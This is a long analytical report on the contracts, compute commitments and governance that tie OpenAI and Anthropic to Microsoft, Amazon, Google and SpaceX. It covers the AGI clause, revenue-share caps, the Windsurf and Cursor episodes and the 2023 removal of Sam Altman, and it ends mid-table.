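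Microsoft already uses the licence to reduce its costs. On an April 2026 earnings call, its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors that IP from partnerships was "obviously free to us for a long time" and helped profit margins (Microsoft, 2026). Nadella said on the same call that the company was building on OpenAI's IP to improve its products and make them cheaper to run. His examples were a multi-step search feature in Copilot and a research agent that adjusts its reasoning to the complexity of the request. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, so the IP wasn't strictly free, but the company doesn't pay OpenAI each time it uses a model in this way.

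A copy of a model loses value as newer ones appear, and Microsoft depends on OpenAI to supply the newer ones. According to *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Microsoft engineers reportedly downloaded critical OpenAI software without following the procedures the companies had agreed on. This suggests that the licence works through controlled transfers and that the companies had already quarrelled over them. If OpenAI delayed a transfer, Microsoft might have to sue, and meanwhile it would have to use the last version it had received. The rights to research methods matter because Microsoft would need to know how OpenAI trains its models, as well as how to run them, to build a successor of the same quality.

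### The AGI clause from 2019 to 2026

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traced the clause through OpenAI's public statements. In the first, from July 2019, OpenAI said it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

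Under the 2019 contract, OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached AGI and could then cut off Microsoft's access to its technology, according to The Decoder's summary of reporting by The Information. *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* describes the purpose as preventing commercial exploitation or abuse of new AI capabilities. The nonprofit's board thus held a right of control that Microsoft could not buy out by investing more. The same article adds that the board could also have declared AGI to leave the contract, or threatened to do so to get better terms.

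A second version became public in December 2024, when The Information reported on an undisclosed agreement from 2023. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. This threshold follows from OpenAI's capped-profit structure, although profit is an odd measure of intelligence. Investors who had received their maximum would have no further claim, so Microsoft would lose its rights at about the time OpenAI could afford to pay it off. Willison quotes a 2023 passage in which the columnist Matt Levine imagined something similar, with OpenAI building a superintelligence, paying its investors their capped return and then parting ways with them.

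Accounts of this version differ. The Decoder describes the profit figure as an addition to the Charter's test, so a system would have to both outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and generate the returns. It also cites a source who said Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. Fortune (2025) wrote that before October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. These accounts are compatible if OpenAI's board applied the profit test itself and the result mattered mainly for payments and for technology developed after 2030, but no published document confirms this.

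Microsoft evidently thought the clause could still hurt it. In June 2025, The Decoder reported that Microsoft was withholding its approval of OpenAI's restructuring in order to get the clause removed. Nadella had already dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" (Landymore, *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*). OpenAI was reportedly considering an antitrust complaint.

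Microsoft and OpenAI compromised in October 2025. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* said the power no longer sat solely with OpenAI's board. Under the published wording, the panel could reject a premature declaration, but neither it nor Microsoft could start the process. The terms also reduced a declaration's effect. Microsoft would lose its exclusivity, research rights and revenue share, but would keep its rights to models and products through 2032.

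In February 2026, on the day of the Amazon deal, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged, but they still did not publish the definition. Their statement referred to the terms agreed in October 2025, so it does not show whether the $100 billion test survived that renegotiation. *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, an article on the October deal, describes the test as a previous arrangement. OpenAI also replaced its capped-profit structure with a public benefit corporation that October, so the cap on investors' returns may no longer have existed.

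Two months later, the companies made OpenAI's payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The April announcement does not cover every term that had depended on AGI. Willison read it as the end of the AGI clause, and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft also concluded that the "until AGI" condition was gone, which is right as far as the payments are concerned.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
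|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of the licence | Until AGI | Ended |
| Azure's exclusive right to the API | Until AGI | Ended |
| Licence to research methods | Until verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | Until verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
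| Compute thresholds on Microsoft's models | Until OpenAI declared AGI | Not mentioned |

No AGI term is publicly known to remain in the contract. The one most likely to remain sets the date when Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods ends. The companies described the April deal as an amendment, and an amendment normally leaves in force whatever it does not change. If that term is still in the contract, OpenAI could declare AGI before the end of 2030 and, with the panel's agreement, end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's newest training methods and unreleased models. But the companies may have deleted the term without mentioning the deletion in their five-point summary.

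### What an early declaration was worth

OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, according to a source who spoke to CNBC (cited in Quartz, 2026). Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) gives the same rate. The two companies have not published the rate or said exactly which revenue it applies to.

Suppose OpenAI earns $50 billion a year, all of it subject to the revenue share. At 20 percent, it pays Microsoft $10 billion a year. Under the October 2025 terms, the revenue share ended when the panel verified AGI. If the panel did so at the end of 2028 instead of the end of 2030, OpenAI would keep two years of payments, or $20 billion. Under the April 2026 terms, OpenAI owes the same amount through 2030 regardless of when AGI is reached.

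The $20 billion in this example is more than Microsoft had invested in OpenAI by the time of the restructuring. At OpenAI's actual 2025 revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*), two years of payments would have come to only $5.2 billion. The incentive to declare AGI early would therefore have grown with OpenAI's sales, which would probably have been high by the time a claim to AGI became plausible. Microsoft would have had an equally large incentive to dispute the claim.

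The October agreement also spread the payments "over a longer period of time", which probably meant that OpenAI could pay the same $20 billion more slowly. A larger problem for OpenAI was that the published terms set no final date for the revenue share. If the panel never verified AGI, OpenAI might have gone on paying after 2030.

In April, Microsoft gave up that possibility and accepted a cap on total payments. In exchange, no declaration of AGI could stop the payments early. The companies did not publish the cap, but HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* puts it at $38 billion. At $10 billion a year, OpenAI would reach that amount in 3.8 years, or in late 2030 if the cap counted only payments from the start of 2027.

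HotHardware also reports an estimate that the cap saves OpenAI $97 billion compared with an uncapped share at its current growth rate. Adding the cap to that saving gives uncapped payments of $135 billion, which at 20 percent would require $675 billion in revenue, about 52 times what OpenAI earned in 2025. The estimate therefore depends on OpenAI's growth continuing. If revenue falls far short of $675 billion, the cap may never apply, and the fixed end date will have been the more valuable concession.

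### Whether a court or a panel could have applied the definition

A judge asked to apply the Charter's definition would have had to interpret almost every word of it. "Outperform humans" could refer to an average worker or to the best specialist. "Most economically valuable work" could mean most occupations, most tasks or most of the wages that people earn. If it included physical work such as nursing and construction, a model that was better than any accountant or programmer might still fail the test. Fortune's paraphrase of the definition refers to *cognitive* tasks and requires a system to perform them "as well or better than a human", so a system could meet that version years before it met the Charter's.

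Courts usually settle technical questions by hearing expert witnesses from both sides, and they are reluctant to declare a signed contract too vague to enforce. But experts disagree about what AGI means as well as about the facts, and a judge would have had few earlier cases or established industry standards to help choose between the experts. Drafts and emails from the negotiations might have helped if they contained examples of systems that the parties agreed would or would not count as AGI.

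The profit test was ambiguous, though it looks easier to apply because accountants can measure profit. As reported, it required systems with the *ability* to generate about $100 billion. If only profits already earned counted, OpenAI was far from meeting it. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to Stan, and The Decoder reported in late 2024 that the company did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If a credible forecast was enough, OpenAI could have relied on the projections it showed investors, and Microsoft could have replied that such projections are routinely optimistic. A court would also have needed to know which costs to subtract and over how many years to add up the profits. OpenAI could influence the result by cutting research spending.

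Under the 2019 clause, a court might never have reached these questions. If the contract gave the decision to OpenAI's board, the judge would probably have asked only whether the directors decided honestly and on reasonable grounds, a much easier standard to meet. Microsoft would have looked for evidence that the board had declared AGI to save money. A declaration during negotiations over the contract would have been particularly suspect.

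The panel could also have reached a binding result with a vague definition of AGI, because courts generally accept the answer when a contract leaves a question to independent experts. The exceptions are fraud, bias, or experts answering a different question from the one in the contract. The panel's decision would have depended heavily on who sat on it, and the companies did not disclose the members, how they would choose them or what criteria the panel would use. A specialist who judged AGI by its performance on tests might have verified it years before one who wanted to see it replace workers across the economy. Because billions of dollars were at stake, the partners would have had good reason to fight over each appointment, and they could have challenged any specialist who had worked for, invested in or received funding from either company.

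The panel could therefore have settled a dispute, but its answer would have reflected the members' own idea of AGI as much as the contract's. The April terms spared both companies that risk, at least financially.

### Limits on Microsoft's own models

The agreements restricted Microsoft as well as OpenAI. In October 2025 the companies announced that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties", which implies that the earlier contract had prevented it from doing so. Microsoft had apparently agreed not to compete in OpenAI's main line of research, even though it had far more money and computing power than OpenAI.

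Under the new permission, if Microsoft used OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before AGI had been declared, its models would be "subject to compute thresholds". The companies said these were significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, but did not publish the numbers or say what happens when a model reaches them. The natural reading is that Microsoft could build on OpenAI's methods up to a certain scale and would then need to stop, obtain consent or continue without OpenAI's IP.

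How the contract measures compute could make a large difference. The announcement refers to the *size of systems*, which suggests a limit on the number or power of the chips working together. A company can partly avoid such a limit by training for longer, since half as many chips running for twice as long perform the same number of calculations. A limit on the total number of calculations would prevent this. If the number is fixed, either kind of limit becomes tighter as developers build larger systems, and a threshold well above anything in use in October 2025 could be an ordinary size for a frontier model a few years later.

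The published wording also ties the thresholds to a *declaration* of AGI, whereas the payments depended on the panel's *verification*. On a literal reading, if OpenAI had declared AGI but failed to persuade the panel, Microsoft would have been released from the thresholds and OpenAI would still have owed it the revenue share. The parties probably did not intend this, and the full contract may prevent it. If it does not, OpenAI had a reason to avoid declaring AGI too early.

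Models that Microsoft builds without OpenAI's IP fall outside the condition. HotHardware reports that Microsoft introduced seven models of its own at its 2026 Build conference, including MAI-Thinking-1, its first reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem before answering). Microsoft trained it from scratch on commercially licensed data, without using the outputs of OpenAI's or anyone else's models. HotHardware presents this as a selling point for customers with strict compliance rules. It would also help Microsoft argue that the thresholds do not apply. OpenAI could still argue that Microsoft's engineers had used confidential training methods learned through the licence. That claim would be hard to prove or refute, because using a known method leaves less evidence than copying a file.

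Microsoft has been allowed to pursue AGI since October 2025, although HotHardware credits the April 2026 deal with freeing it to compete. Microsoft was already selling its own speech and image models when it spoke to investors two days after the April announcement. The April summary does not mention the thresholds, so they may still apply to any Microsoft model that uses OpenAI's methods.

### The Windsurf purchase

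Microsoft's licence also affected which companies OpenAI could buy. In early May 2025, OpenAI agreed to pay $3 billion for Windsurf, a start-up formerly called Codeium whose software helps programmers write code, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*. The purchase would have given OpenAI a product and users in one of the busiest parts of the AI market.

If OpenAI had bought Windsurf, Microsoft would have gained rights to Windsurf's technology, because it had rights to OpenAI's IP. According to Thurrott's *Thanks, Microsoft! Google Snags Top Windsurf Talent After Nixed OpenAI Deal*, Windsurf's executives objected to sharing product information with Microsoft, whose GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code compete with Windsurf's product. OpenAI asked Microsoft for an exception. Microsoft had granted one when OpenAI bought IO, a hardware start-up led by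 the designer Jony Ive, because Microsoft had no plans to make AI devices for consumers. It refused to grant one for Windsurf.

OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate with Windsurf then expired, which left Windsurf free to negotiate with other companies. Fortune (2025) reported on 11 July that an OpenAI spokesperson had confirmed the expiry. On the same day, Google announced that it was hiring Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and a small group of employees. Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025) cited people familiar with the deal as saying that Google was paying about $2.4 billion for the staff and a licence. Google took no stake in Windsurf. Cognition, another maker of AI coding tools, took over much of what remained of the company.

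OpenAI confirmed only that its exclusivity had expired, so the explanation involving Microsoft comes from press reports. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* says Microsoft's access to the technology was part of the reason the deal failed, so there may have been others. Still, the reports agree on the obstacle, and their account fits what the companies have published about the licence.

Microsoft could have this effect just by refusing to change its existing contract with OpenAI, without needing a vote or veto over acquisitions. OpenAI could legally have bought Windsurf and shared its technology with Microsoft, but Windsurf's executives did not want to hand their work to a competitor, and OpenAI had little reason to spend $3 billion on a product that Microsoft could also use. Any start-up that competed with Microsoft would have had the same reason to prefer another buyer.

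The October 2025 terms made permanent an exception for consumer hardware, which covers purchases like IO. The companies announced no such exception for software, and Microsoft kept its own access when the licence became non-exclusive in April 2026. Unless the full contract treats acquired technology differently, OpenAI would face much the same problem if it tried to buy a company like Windsurf before the end of 2032.

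## Control of the computing supply

Microsoft could keep running OpenAI's models without OpenAI because it has a licence to them and its own data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic own their models but rent much of their computing, so a supplier with no voting rights can still affect what they train, sell or postpone. The supplier's power comes from ordinary contract terms on minimum spending, future orders, delivery, termination and funding.

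### Minimum spending and first refusal

A purchase commitment costs the developer money when the developer uses less computing than it promised to buy. Anthropic's agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft require minimum spending "regardless of actual usage", according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026), which analyses the October prospectus. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, subject to some adjustments. The table gives the main terms. Its Google figure comes from the amended prospectus of 2 November, as reported in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

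| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to remedy |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | As above, but it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivered |
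| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

These minimums make it more expensive for Anthropic to buy elsewhere or to pause, though they forbid neither. If it moved work from Amazon to Google, it could pay for the same work twice. If it held back a model over safety concerns, its sales would fall while the minimums stayed the same. The financial pressure would build over months or years because, as Sean notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026), Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver capacity. A short delay to one model would therefore cost much less than a long pause.

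The October prospectus left Anthropic's total commitments blank, so commentators added up the parts. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) estimated as much as $750 billion, and others estimated roughly $800 billion. The amendment of 10 November put the total at $900.9 billion, most of it for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year after 30 September 2026. That is slightly more than Anthropic's annual revenue would be if sales stayed at their third-quarter level of $17.0 billion, or about $68 billion a year.

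Anthropic has enough cash to cover a shortfall for a while, but it has committed to spend much more on computing than its customers have committed to spend with it. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and Kahn reports that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Amodei has said that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, to make sure it can pay for its computing. He also said that buying too little computing could send customers to competitors.

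A right of first refusal, like the one Microsoft held over OpenAI's computing until October 2025, applies when the developer wants to place a new order. The developer has to wait while the holder decides, and other suppliers have less reason to prepare a serious bid if the holder can take the order anyway.

OpenAI's $250 billion Azure order in the October 2025 agreement is about twice Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, puts OpenAI's computing commitments at roughly $750 billion, so Azure may account for about a third of them. OpenAI used to depend more on Microsoft. Cape Fear Advisors cites press reports that OpenAI's audited accounts show close to half of the company's $34 billion in 2025 costs going to Microsoft.

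OpenAI no longer has to ask Microsoft before ordering computing, and in February 2026 it added $100 billion to its contract with AWS. But its Azure order has some of the same effect as Microsoft's old right to be asked first, because OpenAI can't spend that money on another cloud and has good reason to use capacity it must pay for. Neither company has published how long the order runs or the conditions for ending it.

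### Late delivery

A supplier can also limit a developer by delivering machines late, even unintentionally. The developer may have to postpone a training run or turn customers away until it finds other machines.

Anthropic's amended prospectus warns that some suppliers depend on outside financing and that, if they lose it, capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either carry termination rights that a party can already use or depend on conditions such as the supplier obtaining financing, buildings or regulatory approval. $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a smaller cloud company, ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility. Anthropic expects to pay only 2 percent of the $213.8 billion by the end of September 2027, so most of this capacity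 is due after that date.

Anthropic's third-quarter results give an idea of what a computing shortage costs. The company bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. Its spending on computing and infrastructure rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue, and it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million. The loss also reflected $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

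No supplier seems to have caused that shortage. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* says that demand for Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork products surprised the company. But if a supplier delivered late, Anthropic would have to buy replacement capacity in the same expensive short-term market.

### Funding released in stages

Some of Anthropic's suppliers have also promised it money that it can draw only after meeting conditions. If it misses a target, it loses access to the next payment, possibly when it asks for the money.

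Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting Anthropic shares under an agreement signed in March 2026. According to Zinner, Anthropic can ask for up to $20 billion more until December 2030, depending on conditions in certain computing contracts with third parties and on its revenue over the previous twelve months. Google can defer the part tied to revenue if Anthropic misses the targets. Rijo, citing the exhibits, reports that Google can tie $30 billion to revenue targets, but Zinner's figures reach that total only with the shares Google has already bought. Because Anthropic redacted the targets, outsiders can't tell how close it is to missing one, though it says it has historically exceeded them.

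Amazon's further funding of up to $15 billion depends on computing capacity and becomes available in steps of $5 billion as milestones are met. Zinner describes these as milestones for Anthropic, but Cape Fear Advisors, citing Amazon's quarterly report, says that what is probably the same funding becomes available when Amazon meets milestones for delivering computing capacity. If Cape Fear's description is right, Anthropic would go without both machines and money when Amazon delivered late, and Amazon would have some control over when it had to pay.

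Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. When they fall due, Amazon can subtract the debt from what it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements rather than wait for a cash payment.

Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in 2026, so neither investor could stop it from operating by withholding these sums that year. The terms would matter more in a downturn, because if sales fell far enough, Anthropic could lose access to Google's money while still owing Google its minimum payments.

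### Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX

SpaceX acquired the Grok models when it bought Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026. Grok did not need all of xAI's computing, and in May Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, from SpaceX. The original price was $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) totalled at nearly $45 billion. SpaceX said in its final prospectus in June that either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice, but could not give that notice during the first three months.

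The companies have since replaced those terms. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared them with Anthropic's October prospectus, which describes agreements worth up to $120.5 billion in total, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. Anthropic expected full delivery in December 2026. Neither side can cancel the first agreement until January 2027 or the second until March 2027. After that, either side can still leave on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could stop supplying Anthropic under the first agreement in early April 2027 and under the second by the end of May.

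At the full rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as the $9.9 billion it spent on all computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX probably accounts for a smaller share of Anthropic's computing capacity than of its spending, since short-term capacity costs more. Even so, Anthropic would find it very hard to replace that much capacity in 90 days.

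Copying a model to another data centre is easier than the rest of the move, for which Anthropic would have to find enough free chips, adapt its software to them, test the result and transfer its customers' requests. Rolfes (2026), an analyst at PitchBook, estimated in *Anthropic* that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, including duplicate capacity, changes to Anthropic's systems and slower service. He didn't show how he reached this figure in June, when the contract was worth $1.25 billion a month. If the cost has grown in line with the contract, it is now about $7 billion to $12 billion.

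Anthropic could afford that, but it might not find the machines in time. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that Andrew Moore, a former head of Google Cloud AI, expected the company to have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months. Only the three-month plan would fit within the notice period. If Anthropic ran short, it would have to either limit its customers' use of Claude or slow the training of new models. SpaceX would have forced this choice by giving notice, but it would have no say in which option Anthropic chose.

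In November, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that SpaceX could use the clause more profitably by cancelling and then offering the same machines back at two or three times the price, according to *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. This would be a form of hold-up, in which one partner uses the other's dependence to get better terms. Doubling the price would cost Anthropic an extra $3.1 billion a month, which after about four months would add up to more than even the higher estimate of the cost of moving. Anthropic would therefore have reason to keep paying the higher price only if it could not get enough machines elsewhere.

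Palihapitiya expected computing to become scarcer because newly elected governors might slow the construction of data centres. Musk replied that the clause could also work against SpaceX, which would earn less if computing became plentiful and cheap.

In June, SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it could "easily" give the capacity to other customers because frontier computing was in short supply. SpaceX had a reason to play down its dependence on Anthropic, because it would have had to file the contracts publicly if its business depended substantially on them. By the third quarter, one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue. In November, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the two companies together brought in more than half of SpaceX's revenue.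 SpaceX would lose a lot of money if it ended Anthropic's contract and could not quickly find another customer.

The clause is also useful to Anthropic, which plans to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity as it becomes available. Cape Fear Advisors expects the SpaceX contract to be the first that Anthropic drops. SpaceX's threat to leave should therefore be strongest in 2027, before most of the new capacity arrives, and weaken afterwards if the other suppliers deliver on time.

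### Whether SpaceX can withdraw computing over Claude's behaviour

Soon after Anthropic and SpaceX announced their deal in May, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX could take its machines back if Claude did things that "harm humanity". The announcement did not mention this right, and both Roytburg and Euronews (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the contract contained it. The contracts are not public, and the terms the companies have disclosed in their prospectuses concern capacity, price, duration and notice.

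Musk was roughly right about another term of the deal. Gizmodo reported that on 28 May he called it a "180 day lease" and said that SpaceX had asked for the short term. At that time, SpaceX's published prospectus mentioned only the 90 days' notice. The June version added three months in which neither side could give notice, for a total of about 180 days. Musk's post about harm to humanity might therefore also describe a real clause, but it might equally refer to the general right to leave on 90 days' notice, or to the usage rules that cloud providers commonly impose on all their customers.

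Once the initial periods end in 2027, SpaceX can withdraw its computing with 90 days' notice and without giving a reason, according to the companies' descriptions of the agreement. It could therefore withdraw over Claude's behavior without a special clause. A clause about harm would matter only if it let SpaceX act sooner, either during the initial periods or with less than 90 days' notice.

If the contract has no such clause and SpaceX switched off the machines early, SpaceX would probably be in breach and Anthropic could sue. A court might eventually award damages, but Anthropic would have no access to the machines in the meantime unless a judge quickly ordered SpaceX to restore it.

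If the clause does exist, its effect depends largely on who decides what counts as harming humanity. Willison assumed that Musk would decide and called the post a new supply risk for Anthropic. The clause could let SpaceX shut off a harmful model, which someone worried about dangerous AI might welcome. It could also let SpaceX, which sells a competing model, punish Anthropic for a policy that Musk disliked. Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months before the deal.

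### Whether several suppliers make a developer independent

Anthropic's best protection against any one supplier is having many. According to Rijo's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (2026), the company uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and GPUs from both Nvidia and AMD, and says it manages them as "a single, fungible pool". Its equipment leases from Broadcom, the largest single item listed, total $161.2 billion, or about 18 percent of the $900.9 billion total. Google's minimum is about 13 percent. No supplier could stop Anthropic's business on its own, whereas Microsoft probably could have stopped OpenAI's when it was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

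Anthropic probably can't move work between chips as easily as the word "fungible" suggests. Each chip design has its own memory, connections and programming tools, so engineers have to adapt a model's software to run efficiently on it. Anthropic has already done much of this work, which makes it easier to move customers' requests from one kind of chip to another. A large training run is harder to move because it usually needs thousands of identical chips linked by a fast network.

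A shared pool also helps only if part of it is unused. Anthropic was buying expensive short-term computing in the third quarter, so it probably had little to spare. Even Google, which designs its own chips and runs one of the largest clouds, rents computing from SpaceX. If SpaceX stopped supplying Anthropic, the other suppliers might be willing to help but have no machines available.

Anthropic's suppliers also rely on some of the same chipmakers. Rijo calculates that up to about $206 billion of Anthropic's capacity deals depend on Nvidia's chips, so a shortage would affect several suppliers at once. Anthropic also depends on Google beyond its cloud contract. Zinner reports that Anthropic has agreed to buy further capacity based on Google's TPUs for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. Google will provide only some of this capacity, but the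 other providers will also need its chips.

Smaller cloud companies could reduce Anthropic's dependence on its competitors, but many have to borrow to build. Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost entirely stopped financing companies that depend on AI data centres for their revenue, and predicted that many small providers would fail. SpaceX would benefit if they did, so he has a stake in the forecast. If he is right, Anthropic will have to rely more on suppliers with their own money, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which all have models that compete with Claude.

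The commitments also limit Anthropic's bargaining power with its suppliers. It can ask several suppliers to compete on price and delivery before it signs, but afterwards it owes each of the large clouds a minimum for seven to ten years and cannot credibly threaten to take all its business elsewhere. Having several suppliers protects Anthropic well if one turns hostile, but much less well if all are short of chips or if its own sales fall.

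### OpenAI's decision to cut off Cursor

AI developers can cut off supply to their customers, just as cloud providers can cut off supply to developers. SpaceX bought Cursor, a popular AI coding tool that had offered OpenAI's models for nearly four years. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, with a proposed shutoff date of 12 November.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that a change-of-control clause in the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after Cursor got a new owner. OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract provided, which came to 76 days. Cursor could keep the existing models until the shutoff in November but would get no new ones, including the forthcoming Astra. Because companies release better models every few months, the lack of new models could hurt Cursor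 well before the shutoff.

OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It cited a broken contract with Twitter, which Musk had bought and which is now part of SpaceX, and Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. A Forbes article that OpenAI linked to described the violation as using OpenAI's data to train xAI's models. This history gave OpenAI reason for concern, but OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the decision, which kept its newest models out of a competitor's product. The change of owner was apparently enough to permit the decision under the contract, without proof of any misuse by Cursor.

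Cursor's users could switch to another company's model far more easily than Anthropic could replace a data centre. SpaceX therefore has more power over Anthropic than a model supplier has over a customer with good alternatives, even when the notice periods are similar.

OpenAI was also in a good position to refuse because it apparently did not rent computing from SpaceX. The customers named in reports of SpaceX's large computing deals are Anthropic, Google and the AI developer Reflection AI. If OpenAI had been renting on Anthropic's terms, SpaceX could have responded to the Cursor decision by giving 90 days' notice to end the deal.

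## What shareholders can compel, and who can stop a model

Suppliers can put pressure on a developer through their contracts, while investors normally rely on votes and lawsuits. Neither votes nor lawsuits gave OpenAI's investors much power in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without consulting them. He returned within five days, but the investors had no legal means of forcing the board to take him back.

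### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent removed Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review later concluded that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the decision. Microsoft had almost no warning, and over the weekend it and the venture capital firm Thrive Capital reportedly pressed for Altman's return.

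Shareholders who dislike a board's decision can usually vote the directors out at the next opportunity. OpenAI's investors could not, because the directors sat on the board of a nonprofit, which has no shareholders. The investors held interests in a capped-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. Under the nonprofit's bylaws, a majority of directors could remove any other director without warning or a formal meeting. Microsoft said in December 2023 that it owned no part of OpenAI and was entitled only to a share of its profit distributions.

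In the subsidiary's operating agreement, the contract that defined investors' rights, OpenAI had also advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Under the agreement, the company's duty to its mission came before any obligation to make a profit, and OpenAI warned that the company might never make one.

Reuters reported on 20 November that some investors were studying their legal options with advisers, but none is known to have sued. They would have had a weak case. Delaware law lets a company of this type cancel most of the duties that managers owe to investors, but not the implied duty of good faith. An investor might have won something by proving that the directors had acted dishonestly, but one who complained only that the dismissal had destroyed the value of the investment would have had to explain away the warning. Even a successful suit would probably have led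 to damages years later rather than reinstatement, because judges very rarely order a company to employ a particular chief executive.

OpenAI's employees and Microsoft achieved in days what a suit could not. On 20 November Microsoft said it would hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to lead a new research team. Of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, 745 eventually signed a letter threatening to resign and join Altman and Brockman unless the board stepped down. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone.

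The threat was credible because Microsoft could already run OpenAI's models without OpenAI, and with the staff it could have built the next ones. The directors would have kept legal control of an organisation that had almost no staff and still depended on Microsoft for computing. By 22 November they had agreed to bring Altman back. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board, and he did not regain his own seat until the following March.

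The employees also had money at stake. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt, so what the investors wanted also served the employees' financial interests. Loyalty to Altman and anger at the board's thin explanation probably mattered too, but nobody outside can say how much each motive contributed.

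### Who elects the two boards now

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has kept its power over the board. Stokel-Walker reports that it owns 26 percent of the operating company and can appoint and remove every director. Microsoft held 27 percent in October 2025, but its stake has probably fallen since then because OpenAI has sold new shares to Amazon. The stake gives Microsoft no publicly known right to choose a director. But shareholders usually have to approve a merger or a sale of the whole company, and Microsoft was able to delay OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 by withholding its consent.

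The Foundation is less separate from the company than its powers suggest, because most of its directors also sit on the company's board. One exception is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

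Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives the shareholdings from the final prospectus, before the underwriters bought extra shares that slightly diluted everyone's stake.

| Holder | Share of the company | Power over the board |
|---|---|---|
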